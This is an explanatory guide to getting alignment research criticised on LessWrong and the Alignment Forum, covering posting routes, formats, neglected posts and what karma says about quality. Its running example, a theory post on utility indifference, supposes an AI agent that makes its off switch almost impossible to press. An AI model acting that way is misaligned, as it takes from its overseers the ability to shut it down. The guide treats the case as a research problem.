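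Non-members can get a post onto the Alignment Forum by publishing it on LessWrong and waiting for a member or an administrator to promote it, or by submitting it on the Alignment Forum's site, which publishes it on LessWrong immediately and queues it for review. In the forum's rules, the administrators promise a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. They consider how people respond on LessWrong, and a discussion among several forum members counts in a post's favour. Once a post is on the forum, its author can reply to comments there without being a member.

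Theory has had a good reception there, at least in the past. During the forum's trial period, 34 early users rated eight kinds of content by how often they would like to see each one if they saw one post a day. A 4 meant once every one or two weeks, and a 5 meant a third of all posts. New theoretical research came first with 4.4, slightly ahead of machine-learning research with 4.2. Clearer explanations of existing work got 3.7. The survey is about eight years old, and the field has grown a great deal since.

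Becoming a member is much harder than getting a post promoted. The administrators expect a long record of good contributions and usually want several existing members to be excited about the person's work. Working professionally on alignment is not enough. Before the 2021 rules, a researcher who studied how to make AI systems transparent complained that the application form didn't show how high the standard was. He had applied expecting an answer, then learned that the team didn't respond to applications. He had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the forum, and he worried that a membership based on personal trust would look like an old boys' club. One new member publicly asked why the team had approved him, and a moderator answered that he had gone through a pile of old applications before an event and approved three or four.

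The moderator who replied to the complaint compared membership to a seat on a conference committee, since members choose what other people see. By that comparison, access should be judged by how hard it is to submit work, and posting on LessWrong is easier than submitting to a journal. He also estimated that giving feedback on every post and comment would take two or three people working full time. He rejected trial memberships because people who lost theirs would be disappointed or angry. But he conceded that the team might have a blind spot about research on transparency. He proposed the queue with the three-day limit and the one-sentence explanation, which the moderators then adopted.

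The researcher got a clearer procedure for individual posts. He had also asked for acceptance rates or examples of successful applicants, but the published rules contain neither. This matters less to someone who wants criticism, because forum members also read LessWrong, and anyone can join the discussion of a forum post through its LessWrong copy. If nobody has promoted a suitable post after a few days, the author can ask about it through Intercom, the chat button at the bottom right of the page. The moderator said at the time that he received one or two such requests a month and could easily handle ten times as many.

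One user later found it odd that everything submitted to the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong. A moderator replied that the forum's founders had never meant it to be the central place for all alignment discussion, and that the team might rename or even close it. The forum still exists under the same name. Another user, who couldn't post on the forum directly, complained that decent AI posts on LessWrong often go unnoticed among weaker ones.

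### Choosing a format

The format of a post affects what kind of criticism it attracts, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. LessWrong has a separate post type for questions. Questions work well for filling gaps in the author's knowledge of the literature, because a reader can answer with a single link. They work less well for getting a proof checked, because a question long enough to contain the proof is effectively an ordinary post.

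A quick take is a short, informal post. Readers can react to the idea, mention that somebody tried it years ago, or propose a counterexample, but they are unlikely to find a subtle mistake in a definition that the author has only sketched. Even smaller contributions can go in an open thread. *Open Thread Summer 2026* (2026) invites newcomers to introduce themselves and is also for anything worth saying but "not worth its own post." The moderators recommend open threads to new users who want to know whether an idea for a post would be well received.

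Getting critique of details requires a full post, because readers have to see the definition and the steps of the argument. Limiting the post to one claim also makes it harder for commenters to discuss only the parts they find easy.

A sequence, which is a series of linked posts, lets readers criticise each part of a long argument separately, but someone who arrives at the fourth part needs the definitions from the first. It is safer to publish the first part and wait for comments before polishing the rest, since a mistake in a definition would undermine every later part that relies on it.

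If a post only links to a paper, readers have to leave the site to read it, so many comments will probably be about the summary. The moderators sometimes reject text copied from elsewhere if it doesn't seem written for LessWrong readers, and they suggest adding an introduction that explains why those readers might be interested. A theorist with a finished paper should put the main definition, the result and an example in the post, and link to the paper for the full proof.

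New users can also start by commenting on someone else's post. Moderators review a first comment just as they review a first post, but a good comment takes much less time to write and can start to earn karma. The *LessWrong FAQ* recommends reading the site for a while before posting or commenting. The organisers of Dovetail, a research fellowship in agent foundations, opened a thread for their fellows to introduce themselves and collect some karma, because "everyone needs a bit of karma to get started."

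### The editor behind the button

Users with at least 100 karma can get free help before they post from a professional editor paid by LessWrong. A button at the bottom of the site's post editor opens a chat with Justis, who has edited for people in and around the LessWrong community for about a decade. In 2025, he said that he corrects typos and grammar, points out unclear passages, checks whether the argument makes sense, and says whether the post suits LessWrong. He aims to reply within about a day and can leave comments and suggestions in the draft. Authors can send a whole sequence or a text they will publish elsewhere first. By the time he described the service, the team had asked only one person in four years to slow down.

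As of late 2026, the page describing the service gives no sign that it has closed, but there is no recent confirmation that it still runs, so users can check whether the button is there. In *PSA EA Forum feedback service*, Justis offers the same help to users with 200 karma on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site.

One user said all his later writing would improve because Justis had pointed out several mistakes he tended to make. Another got exactly the feedback they wanted and saw several changes to make, but other things came up and the draft stayed unpublished. Both were satisfied customers commenting under the announcement, so their reports don't show how often the service finds serious problems.

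Justis says he is numerate enough to follow most technical submissions. He might well notice that the shutdown draft's conclusion doesn't follow from its theorem, which would be very useful. But an editor can't be expected to know what became of utility indifference, or to think of the agent that satisfies the definition while ignoring the switch. A specialist might quickly see either problem, and the editor is better at making sure the specialist understands the claim. Most people writing their first post don't have 100 karma, so they need a friend to edit for clarity instead.

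### Posting the shutdown draft

The most interesting part of the shutdown draft is now the two-policy example, in which an indifferent agent still blocks the operator from reaching the switch.

The author could begin with a question, either in the current open thread or as a question post: "Utility indifference doesn't stop an agent from blocking its off switch by accident. Has anyone proposed a condition that does?" A question like this takes ten minutes to write and very little time to review. If someone replies with a link to a paper that answers it, the author has saved weeks.

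If nobody does, a short post comes next. Its title should state the claim, for example "An agent that doesn't mind being switched off can still block the switch." The opening might read:

"This post is for people who have thought about how to make AI systems accept shutdown. An agent can expect the same utility whether or not someone presses its off switch, and still choose a plan that makes pressing it almost impossible. The example below shows this with two policies and four numbers."

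A moderator can see from these lines who the post is for, what it claims and what evidence it offers, and a specialist can decide whether to continue. The example should follow immediately, with a link to earlier work on utility indifference. The author should also say in the main text that the example assumes an agent with one fixed utility. Readers who doubt that real AI systems resemble such agents will then know the author has considered this, and can explain why the difference matters here.

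The post should end with questions that a reader can answer in a comment. One is whether the example satisfies the usual definition of utility indifference or the author has simplified away something important. Another is whether any condition would make the agent avoid policy B without giving it a reason to press the switch itself. An obvious fix is to reward the agent for leaving the switch within reach, and a reader who has tried that may know how it fails.

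The theorem, its restriction to policies under which a press is possible, and its proof can go at the end in a collapsible section, which LessWrong's editor provides. Any Lean file belongs there too, in a code block. Readers who want to check the mathematics can open the section, and the others will still have seen the part the author is least sure about. The author should leave out the project's history, the name "shutdown-neutral" and the rest of the 20 pages, at least until a reader asks for them.

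## Why many posts get little substantive response

Suppose the author posts the two-policy example, and three weeks later it has a few upvotes and no comments. The author had hoped for at least one substantive comment, meaning one that engages with a specific claim, definition or step and could change the work. The author can't tell whether readers found the example wrong, dull or too hard, or whether the few people who could have answered never saw it, and would need to do something different in each case.

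### Five weeks without a comment

This happens to established researchers too. At the end of 2021, Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proposed a formal answer to the problem of naturalized induction, an old question in agent foundations about how an agent should form beliefs about a universe it is part of, rather than one it observes from outside. In the proposal, the agent considers hypotheses about physical states and computations together. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe is running, and this lets the agent locate itself.

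To follow the post, readers needed to know infra-Bayesianism, a theory of uncertainty that Vanessa Kosoy had introduced in an earlier series of posts and that doesn't reduce to ordinary probabilities. They couldn't skip the theory, because with ordinary probabilities the bridge transform breaks down and implies that more or less every program is always running. To check the proofs, they had to read two further posts.

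Kosoy had worked on alignment for years and was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for agent foundations. But more than five weeks after she published her post, nobody had commented. She mentioned on a weekly call for alignment researchers that she would like feedback. Another participant thought she seemed disappointed, and the next day published *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks*, where "AF" is the Alignment Forum. The participant had learned that Kosoy's post offered the first formal decision theory to handle naturalized induction, and wanted to know why nobody had responded. Perhaps people were busy over the holidays, or few readers could follow the mathematics. Or perhaps the post had dropped off the front page and no other post linked to it, so nothing reminded people of it.

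Attention came later. Filan (2022) devoted a podcast episode, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, to the work that April. One reader commented under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that they too had been intimidated by all the math but wanted to understand it at some point. A year on, Kosoy reviewed her own post. She had found no new problems with the framework, and she named the strongest objection to it, an apparent conflict between one of its principles and the kind of preferences humans have. Every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

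### A search for neglected posts

The participant who had heard Kosoy on the call also went through about 200 posts on the Alignment Forum, looking for original research that was more than two weeks old and had at least 20 points, but had no comments or links from anyone else on the forum. They found posts other than Kosoy and Appel's that met all of these conditions.

The search doesn't measure how common neglect is. It didn't count comments on LessWrong, so some of the posts may have had a good discussion there. The searcher also warned that readers may like a straightforward, self-contained post and have nothing to add. But a single useless comment kept a post off the list. The searcher conceded in the discussion that counting comments didn't provide enough signal.

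For an unaffiliated theorist, the 20-point minimum matters more than any of this. The minimum was meant to select posts the community had thought somewhat valuable, so it left out posts that hardly anyone had noticed. The search also covered only the Alignment Forum, where a newcomer's post appears only if a member or administrator promotes it. If newcomers' posts are ignored more often, a search like this would miss most of them.

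There seems to be no later count for alignment posts. The team behind the planned Alignment journal has since described feedback on online forums as extremely uneven, often lacking deep expert review for anything but the most popular work. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, from people building an alternative. But scientists in other fields have also found it hard to get readers to comment. The US National Library of Medicine closed PubMed Commons, its system for commenting on biomedical papers, in 2018 because so few people used it.

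The searcher argued that even a 10% chance that a good post had been forgotten, and its author delayed, would justify occasionally reminding people of such posts. Authors might be too shy to do it themselves. At least one reader wrote that the list had prompted them to read and comment on a post about how DeepMind trained a set of AI agents.

Jon Garcia suggested a more automatic system in which authors or other users would flag a post as needing feedback, and the site would periodically move it back up the front page, giving it less of a push as comments came in. Another commenter, who expected authors to forget to remove the flag, proposed either limiting each author to two or three flagged posts or giving double karma for comments on flagged posts and taking the extra karma from the author.

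One researcher thought that a good post should get at least a bad comment when no good one is available, because a remark that seems obvious to the commenter may be what the author needed. However, in *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads*, a LessWrong moderator reported that one of the most common complaints about the site was "too many nitpicky comments that feel like they're missing the point". In another discussion, a user said that such comments bothered them less when the commenter admitted to being off the main point, so a reader who has only a minor remark can say so when making it.

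### Difficult mathematics and postponed reading

One reader said they saw *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* and really wanted to look into it, but put it off because of the dense, novel notation and then forgot. They also had a new baby and a paper to revise. They said a comment summarising what another reader got out of the post would have helped.

Because of the mathematics, this reader needed a free evening for a post they could otherwise have read at once, and nothing reminded them of it when they had the time. They hadn't decided that the mathematics was beyond them, so a summary or a worked example would help readers like this more than simpler mathematics.

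Posts can be ignored even when they aren't full of new mathematics. In 2021, when volunteers were looking for posts to review, one author offered a piece on communication and preferences that had never received any feedback, though he still considered it fairly interesting speculation.

The way LessWrong displays posts probably makes the problem worse. Each new comment brings a post back into view, where it can attract more comments, while a post with no comments sinks as newer posts arrive. The first comment may therefore attract more responses than its content alone would. The author can write that comment, for instance by summarising the argument in two sentences and asking about the step they trust least.

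### Experts who read and don't comment

*Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, a 2019 post written after a retreat with many alignment researchers, reports that the vast majority of them posted and commented little or not at all on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Many knew the sites and read at least some of the posts. The writer hadn't had a chance to ask them why, but guessed that the reasons were unpleasant criticism, downvotes, slow replies, and the risk of leaving a public record of being wrong.

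Several people gave their own reasons in the comments. One said that writing comments takes time and that conversation adds more value per minute. He said he could write quick comments, but they would contain errors that a reader might hold against him, though a listener would forgive them. Another felt that the karma system was interfering with his research taste, and he didn't want to drift toward the average taste of LessWrong's users. He also thought readers expected the polish of the site's best-known essayists rather than the style of an informal research conversation.

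Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who also wrote a newsletter summarising the field's papers, and another researcher had been discussing a post in long public comments when they switched to private messages. He estimated that they reached a shared understanding about five times faster than they would have in public, mainly because replies came at once. He could also state something without justifying it and explain only the points on which they disagreed. He doubted that he would understand the transcript two months later, but he published a summary of what they had worked out.

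The people best able to answer a post often have the least need for a forum. Someone who described himself as "basically thinking alone" wanted more discussion on the sites but wasn't surprised that people who attend research retreats don't post much.

A proper review takes much longer than a comment. One academic, commenting under *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their ...*, said he had spent 10 to 15 hours on the last paper he reviewed. Reviewers in his field are unpaid, but they mostly do the work during salaried hours and expect others to review their papers in return. A researcher who spent that long on a stranger's post would usually get neither a salary for the time nor a review in return.

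### Would commenters check the details?

Around the start of 2023, a LessWrong team member encouraged people who wanted more review in alignment to try reviewing posts from 2021 during the site's annual review of older posts. The team member said many people had wished for a better review process and mentioned conversations with Shah, among others. Shah replied that he was not especially optimistic.

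He had often complained that alignment work was conceptually confused or stated points without arguing for them. But he thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, which seemed unlikely. He expected the reviews mostly to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing, when he would usually find critique of the details more useful.

Another commenter suggested a two-part review that would cover importance and details separately. This commenter had the impression that discussions on the two sites already contained a lot about importance and little about details, and guessed that detailed comments from people with different worldviews would help. Shah still predicted that reviewers wouldn't engage well with details, mostly because existing comments on the two sites didn't seem very good at it and typical commenters didn't know enough machine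 learning to judge the details of a machine-learning paper. The lack of machine-learning knowledge matters less for theory, since plenty of LessWrong readers can follow an argument about expected value even if they couldn't tell whether someone had trained a model properly.

One reply disputed Shah's claim that reviewers must be better than authors, arguing that they only need to make different mistakes from the author to notice problems the author missed. Shah agreed that he had overstated his case, but he still didn't expect reviewers to catch the problems. The reply seems right about the shutdown draft, since a reviewer doesn't need to be a better alignment theorist than the author to find the division by zero.

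A member of the LessWrong team guessed that Shah and Buck Shlegeris, another sceptical researcher, could write good reviews but were too busy and didn't expect reviews to accomplish much. Shah said this was partly true, but that he had written several technical reviews as comments in the previous six months. Most of the research he felt optimistic about appeared in papers rather than LessWrong posts, and he gave their authors feedback privately. Publishing that feedback would take "maybe 10x more work", he said, because he would have to make it understandable to people with wildly different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. He also suspected that his public reviews had little value for anyone except the person who wrote the post.

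The figures of five and ten times are one researcher's guesses, and they compare different things, but both suggest that answering privately takes an expert far less effort than answering publicly. An expert who never comments on posts may therefore still answer an author's specific question by message. Nobody else learns from the answer, though, unless the author gets permission to post a summary.

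Another view in the exchange was that nothing needs fixing, because alignment researchers are good at sending drafts to their peers and the Alignment Forum also provides useful feedback. Seb Farquhar thought this was unlikely. He expected people to give too little careful feedback because it takes effort, and authors to seek too little of it because criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable to receive and hard to act on. He worried that alignment researchers would form cliques that each felt good about their own work and didn't engage with other researchers' concerns.

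Unaffiliated theorists who send a draft only to people who already like theorems about shutdown are avoiding the discomfort of criticism, even if they feel they ask for enough of it. If those readers are enthusiastic and nobody else responds, the author still doesn't know what a sceptic would say.

### Readers who reject the premises

Shah's strongest reason for staying away in 2019 was that most people on the two sites held a cluster of assumptions he didn't share, which he called "viewpoint X". They concentrated on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, wanted precision where he preferred robustness to errors, and expected each idea to connect, step by step, to a complete solution. He looked through roughly the last 20 posts on the Alignment Forum and put all of them in this cluster, apart from newsletters and a retrospective.

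He didn't think the viewpoint was entirely wrong. But he expected people who focused on exact precision and simple utility functions to give him fairly useless criticism of his own work, which he would feel obliged to answer anyway. Another commenter, who shared this frustration, compared it to trying to discuss how a shade of green affects an object with a critic who wants to argue that green doesn't exist.

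The shutdown post resembles viewpoint X in several ways, because it describes an agent with a fixed utility and relies on an exact equation. Readers who share Shah's doubts might stop after the opening lines without finding a mistake in the example. The mix of people on the sites may have changed since 2019, but readers who reject the premise still have to write a comment to tell the author so, and they have probably written that comment before.

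Readers may also have given up on changing anyone's mind. Shah guessed that he had spent about six months in total debating these underlying disagreements. Another participant thought such debates had produced good work and influenced many readers, but hadn't really changed the minds of the people arguing. Someone else replied that two experts from different schools shouldn't expect to agree after a week of talking, and that researchers should try making resolving the disagreement their main focus for six months. Shah thought the main difficulty was finding approaches that would make progress. An author can't expect readers to settle such a disagreement in the comments, but can learn which premise they reject.

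### Unclear, weak or too finished

An experienced LessWrong writer compared several of his posts and tried to explain why some had done much better than others. He was disappointed by the reception of a post about genetic fitness, which he had worked hard on and thought important. Commenters showed him that its central thesis was a little muddled. He clarified it in the comments, but suspected that some people had stopped reading before they got that far. He was lucky that some readers commented, because otherwise he might have blamed the topic.

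A post can also be too complete to attract comments. One contributor to *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* argued that a list of results seems final. He compared it with music forums on Reddit, where people who post finished music get fewer comments than people who ask for help. He blamed himself for the lack of comments on his own finished results, but didn't think he had the skill to write posts that raise interesting questions instead. The comparison is informal, but it fits theory well, because readers who believe a complete proof have little left to do except vote. This is one more reason to end the shutdown post with questions.

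The work may also be weak. Shah's complaints about confused work suggest that many more posts disappoint him than he has time to answer. But silence is poor evidence that any particular post is weak. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* met the same silence for five weeks, and within months Filan considered it worth an episode. One Effective Altruism Forum user pointed out that people who never hear what is wrong with a bad idea stay stuck and lose time they could have spent on something else.

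### Machine-written posts

LLM-written posts give readers another reason to ignore unknown authors. A daily reader of the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the site's list of all posts now filled up with work by new users, perhaps 15 to 20 posts a day, and that reading the titles alone was tiring. The reader wanted to give newcomers a chance, but said that new users' long, complicated posts with no upvotes were usually fully AI-generated and a waste of time.

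Another user argued that writing a normal post takes much longer than reading it, so readers could assume that the author had thought the idea worth some work. An AI-generated post takes its author very little effort but may still take a reader half an hour to assess. Others objected that posts should be judged on their merits. One, who worked more than 60 hours a week, said they often had to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and not developing it at all, and felt increasingly alienated from the community.

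Machine-written posts probably affect LessWrong less directly, because moderators there reject most of them before other users see them. Readers may still be quicker than before to leave a long post by someone they don't know. That can't explain what happened to Kosoy and Appel, who published their work a year before ChatGPT was released. Even without machine-written posts, many alignment posts would probably still get no useful comments.

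### Finding the cause

An author can't identify the cause by looking at the silent post, but can change one thing at a time and see what happens. These tests cost little, apart from the rewriting that may follow:

| Possible cause | A way to test it | What to do if the test points that way |
|---|---|---|
| The writing is unclear | Have a friend with some mathematics read for five minutes, then state the main claim | Rewrite the title and opening until a new reader gets the claim right |
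| Readers missed or forgot the post | Comment under it with a short summary and one question | Link to it from later posts, and avoid publishing during holidays |
| The mathematics is too demanding | Publish the smallest example as a quick take, without the proof | Put the example first and offer to explain the proof to anyone interested |
| The post looks finished | Ask the unsolved part as a separate question | Give the open problem more space than the result |
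| It reads like LLM text | Ask a regular LessWrong reader whether they would suspect it | Rewrite the text by hand and explain where the idea came from |
| Experts have no time | Send one of them a question they can answer in a sentence | Keep questions that short, and let them answer in private |
| Readers reject a premise | Ask whether the result would interest them if it were true | Defend the premise in its own post, or look for readers who accept it |

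For the shutdown post, the author could test the last two causes by asking the expert one question: "Would a condition that keeps the agent from blocking its switch be useful, or do you think agents with a fixed utility are the wrong thing to study?" If the expert says they are the wrong thing to study, polishing the proof won't help with that reader. If the expert says the condition would be useful, the author can ask about the example. If the expert doesn't answer, they may be busy, but the author can't be very confident of that.

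The tests can also mislead, so it is better to try two or three before rewriting the post. A quick take may attract replies because it appeared on a quiet day, and a friend may understand the claim because they have heard the author talk about it.

Weak work is the hardest cause to detect by trial and error, because a weak post may get no response whatever the author changes. Strangers also find it awkward to answer "Is this any good?" honestly, so the author can instead ask them for the first sentence they didn't believe. An expert who thinks the whole approach is confused can answer that in a minute without writing a review, and if several readers name the same sentence, the author knows where to start.

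## What karma and comments say about quality

Suppose the shutdown post does better after a rewrite. A month later it has 23 karma and four comments, and its author wonders whether the example is any good. The author can't interpret the 23 without knowing how LessWrong calculates karma.

### How a score arises

LessWrong gives more weight to votes from users with more karma. A single click casts a normal vote, and holding the button down casts a strong one. A help page by jimrandomh and others lists the weights, of which these are a selection:

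| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A score of 20 can therefore come from twenty newcomers, from ten regulars with 1,000 karma each, or from two strong votes by people with 25,000. The site also casts an upvote for the author by default. Because downvotes are subtracted, a post with 50 points up and 30 down has the same score as one with 20 up and none down, even though only the first divided its readers.

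Users disagree about whether weighted votes are a good idea. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum also weights votes by karma, and *Revisiting the karma system* objects that giving the most active users extra voting power strengthens groupthink, because they are probably the most committed to the movement's existing beliefs. A LessWrong administrator argues that weighting should make people trust scores more, because on most of the internet new users arrive whenever something becomes popular and dominate the voting. The heaviest votes don't necessarily belong to specialists. Users earn them by writing things other users like, so a strong vote from a popular essayist with 25,000 karma counts ten times as much as one from a probability theorist who joined last week.

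Voters also mean different things by a vote. LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, but a member of its team guessed from interviews that 30% to 60% of users have a "correct" score in mind and vote to move the post's score towards it. Someone who likes the shutdown post but thinks it deserves about 20 may not vote if its score is already 23.

Since 2022, comments have had a separate agreement vote that doesn't affect anyone's karma. A reader can upvote a well-argued objection while disagreeing with it, or upvote an expert's explanation without claiming to know whether it is true. One critic doubted that people would use the agreement vote to judge truth rather than to show which side they were on. The score can also be hard to interpret, since a zero might come from no votes or from a dozen on each side. When the feature arrived, GreaterWrong, an alternative viewer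 for the site, solved this by showing the number of votes on each side. Posts had no agreement vote, so the 23 mixes approval of the topic, the writing and the conclusion.

Karma also depends on the size of the audience. *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* found that the average karma of EA Forum posts rose steadily for years before levelling off. An author should therefore compare a post's score with those of posts on similar subjects from the same few months, rather than with that of a famous post from another year.

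The effect of an author's reputation on votes is harder to measure. An EA Forum user listed the author's fame among the reasons why votes on the two sites don't track impact well. In LessWrong's review of its posts from 2018, one post by an unpopular author finished with a score of −140. An organiser doubted that voters who didn't know the author would have given it such a low one.

### Five minutes or a day

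A voter who spends five minutes on the shutdown post can tell whether the title is clear, the opening is interesting and the author sounds reasonable. Unusually for a post, they can also check the example in that time, because it has only two policies and four numbers. No one would have reached the proof in five minutes of reading the original 20-page draft.

Answering the post's closing questions about the definition of utility indifference and possible fixes could take a day. Few voters will spend that long, and the votes of those who do count no more than votes from other users with the same karma.

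As one EA Forum user put it, most readers will never be qualified to judge the quality of a niche post. They can say whether they found it interesting, but a post can be interesting, accessible and wrong. Another reader said they mostly read community posts because they take less energy, but save almost all their upvotes for technical posts to nudge people towards reading them. So some votes on a theory post may be encouragement to write more theory.

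Topics that everyone can judge have an advantage for the same reason. An EA Forum staff member argued that posts about the community, or on subjects where everyone has an opinion, get more karma than the community's own priorities would justify. Most votes are upvotes, so a post usually gains karma when more readers feel able to vote on it. Her example was that a discussion of the site's font may attract more attention than one about improving fact-checking, which probably matters more.

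Several people replied that this may be fine. A general reader can expect to understand and enjoy a high-karma post, which is useful when choosing what to read. The staff member agreed that karma exists mainly to order the front page and didn't think it had to be proportional to value. On this view, the shutdown post's author is trying to get information from karma that it wasn't designed to provide.

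### Early votes and first comments

Later voters can usually see earlier votes and may follow them. In early 2012, a LessWrong reader noticed that the first comment on many of the highest-scoring posts began with the word "upvoted". He suspected that such comments attracted more votes. Someone else pointed out that the posts might have received both the comments and the votes because they were excellent.

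Randomly assigning comments can separate these explanations. In *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern created a second account and recruited a few other frequent writers. Each time one of them published a post, they flipped a coin to decide whether the account would leave a positive or negative comment with a generic reason, such as "rigorous use of math" or "too heavy on math". They did not vote from the account. A month later, Gwern recorded the post's karma.

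Of the experiment's 17 posts, the eight with a positive comment averaged 44 karma and the nine with a negative comment averaged about 21. But one post with 120 karma accounts for much of the gap, and without it the positive group averages 33. A test that assumes no particular distribution of scores gave a p-value of 0.11, or 0.20 without that post, so chance could easily explain the difference. Gwern also fitted a model that produced a far smaller p-value, but it assumes much less spread than these scores have. He still took the results as some evidence of an effect, because an experiment this small could only reach the usual significance threshold if the effect were implausibly large.

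The planted negative comments averaged about −6 karma and the positive ones near zero, although both gave equally thin reasons. Gwern concluded that LessWrong was hostile to poorly argued criticism but tolerated empty praise. A reader with a half-formed doubt may reasonably be more reluctant to comment than a reader with a compliment.

Much stronger evidence comes from *Social influence bias*, in which Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly altered the ratings of comments on a news site they couldn't name. According to MIT News, the site works much like Reddit, and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. An artificial positive rating made later users 32% more likely to rate a comment positively and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. Users tended to correct artificial negative ratings.

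If the effect were the same on LessWrong, an early upvote would raise a post that would otherwise have reached 20 karma to 25. But the size of the effect varied by topic even on the news site, and readers there were rating short comments. The recovery from negative ratings may be especially unlikely to carry over. LessWrong ranks new posts partly by karma, so an early downvote could push a post out of sight before enough people see it to correct the score.

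### Karma and later judgement

Nobody knows the true quality of most posts, so the available comparisons set karma against some other opinion. LessWrong holds an annual review in which users vote on posts that are at least a year old. One commenter under *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, which discusses the vote on posts from 2018, calculated the correlation between karma and review votes for the 74 or so posts in the final vote. It was 0.355, or 0.425 without the post that finished at −140. The correlation between karma and a post's rank was slightly stronger, at 0.46. A correlation of 0.355 means that a linear fit on karma would account for only about an eighth of the variation in review votes.

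The relationship looked reasonably clear up to about 150 karma and vague above that. The commenter suggested that very popular posts gain votes because they are popular, either through herding or because the site shows them to more people. Another possible reason is that until June 2018, everyone had to vote at full strength.

Review votes are not a neutral standard either. People mostly vote on posts they have read, and they are more likely to have read popular ones. Many of them also cast the original karma votes, so a lasting fashion unrelated to quality would still produce some correlation between karma and review votes. An organiser worried that voters had ranked posts partly by prestige. Each post had only about 10 to 20 voters, and one person spent 465 of their 500 voting points against a single essay.

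The review also covers few posts. Of the 5,330 published in 2022, 168 reached the final vote, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. A correlation measured only among selected posts usually looks weaker than it would across the whole site. The selection also leaves out posts that readers ignored when they appeared and nobody remembered a year later, which is the case an unaffiliated theorist worries about most.

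Specialists voted somewhat differently from users as a whole. When the organisers counted only votes by Alignment Forum users, *Are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, a post on a theoretical alignment question, moved into the top ten overall. In a later review, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19 won by a wide margin among all users, while a draft report on when powerful AI might arrive led clearly among Alignment Forum users. These results don't show that the specialists were right, but an author who wants to know what alignment researchers think is better off asking a few of them than relying on a total that includes everybody.

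Comparisons from the EA Forum point in the same direction, with worse data. One user compared karma with the rankings in a review of the movement's best writing from the past decade and found a correlation of 0.47. He had to assign an arbitrary rank of 1,000 to any reviewed article outside the 371 with the most karma. Another user compared karma with a researcher's estimates of the impact of early prize-winning posts. The correlation was about 0.4, but with only eight posts the p-value was 0.3. The fitted line implied that an excellent blog post deserves only about four more karma than a good one. Both results are consistent with a moderate relationship between karma and value, but the second is also consistent with no relationship.

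That researcher thought upvotes on the two sites don't track impact well, partly because people favour introductory material and beautiful writing. Someone replied that accessible posts can have more impact because more people read and use them. That is a fair point about impact, but accessibility isn't evidence that a post's theorems are true.

### The same work before different readers

The EA Forum allows authors to publish a post there and on LessWrong at once, so the same text gets two scores. One user analysed 189 such posts from March to September 2025 and estimated how much LessWrong karma each type of post received for every 100 points on the EA Forum:

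| Type of post | LessWrong karma per 100 on the EA Forum |
|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 161 |
| AI safety: risks, scenarios and everything not listed below | 151 |
| AI safety: advice, jobs and other practical posts | 97 |
| AI safety: news and facts | 81 |
| Choosing causes and doing the most good | 43 |
| Animal welfare, biosecurity and other causes | 35 |

Relative to its EA Forum karma, a crosspost about productivity can therefore get more than four times as much karma on LessWrong as one about animals. The analyst treated EA Forum karma as a measure of quality, which it isn't, and warned that a few extreme posts strongly influenced the results. He also defined the categories himself, and none is specific to alignment theory. A post's topic clearly affects its karma on LessWrong, but the exact ratios could easily change with another six months of posts.

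Rohin Shah's experience suggests that the same thing happens among alignment posts. He wrote a sequence on how AI systems might learn human values. The third chapter set out the view he wanted to get across, and the first two were meant to help readers with what he called viewpoint X see why someone might hold that view. Posts in the third chapter got fewer votes than most posts in the first two. Readers dropping out as the sequence went on may partly explain this, but some posts in the first chapter that fitted viewpoint X less well also scored lower. Shah was judging the reception of his own work, so he may have overlooked other explanations.

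Another researcher noticed that the posts he put more effort into tended to get less karma. He spent about a month of full-time work on two posts about social status, which had 71 and 36 karma. Three posts he wrote in a few hours each had 57, 60 and 121. He thought a month's work tends to fill a post with technical detail that isn't fun to read, while a quick post contains stories and speculation. In his opinion, the way to gain karma is to have a catchy title, join a current argument and repeat what readers already believe.

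He is especially proud of several posts with very low karma. He judges a post by whether his former self would have learned a lot from it and whether it made progress on a project he cares about. These are sensible questions for someone with a long research agenda, but they don't replace a critic, because a theorist who hasn't noticed that a definition fails will believe it is progress. Someone replied that karma affects how many people see a post, so an author who wants readers has a reason to care about it.

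### Karma as a rough filter

The best argument for using karma is that it's hard for a post to get a moderately high score if everyone finds it worthless. One EA Forum user argued that high karma is good evidence of quality, but low karma is weak evidence that a post lacks it, because good posts can be too technical or go unseen. If so, readers with limited time should start with the higher-scoring posts, and authors can conclude very little from a low score.

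Formal peer review seems to err in the opposite direction. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice tested its reviewing by sending some papers to two independent committees. In 2021, the organisers duplicated about 10% of submissions, and reviewers didn't know that a second committee had the same paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) covers the 882 duplicated papers still under review when authors received their first reviews. Both committees accepted the same 99 papers, and they disagreed about 203, or 23%. Committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed about 35%.

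Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A rejected paper had about a 15% chance of acceptance on a second try. The committees agreed even less about the best work. One picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were picked by both.

Missed errors don't seem to explain most of this. The conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. It rejected only four papers on those grounds, and in two further cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. The reviewers may have missed other errors, since most wouldn't have checked every proof. But in most cases, two groups of competent people apparently disagreed about how good the same paper was.

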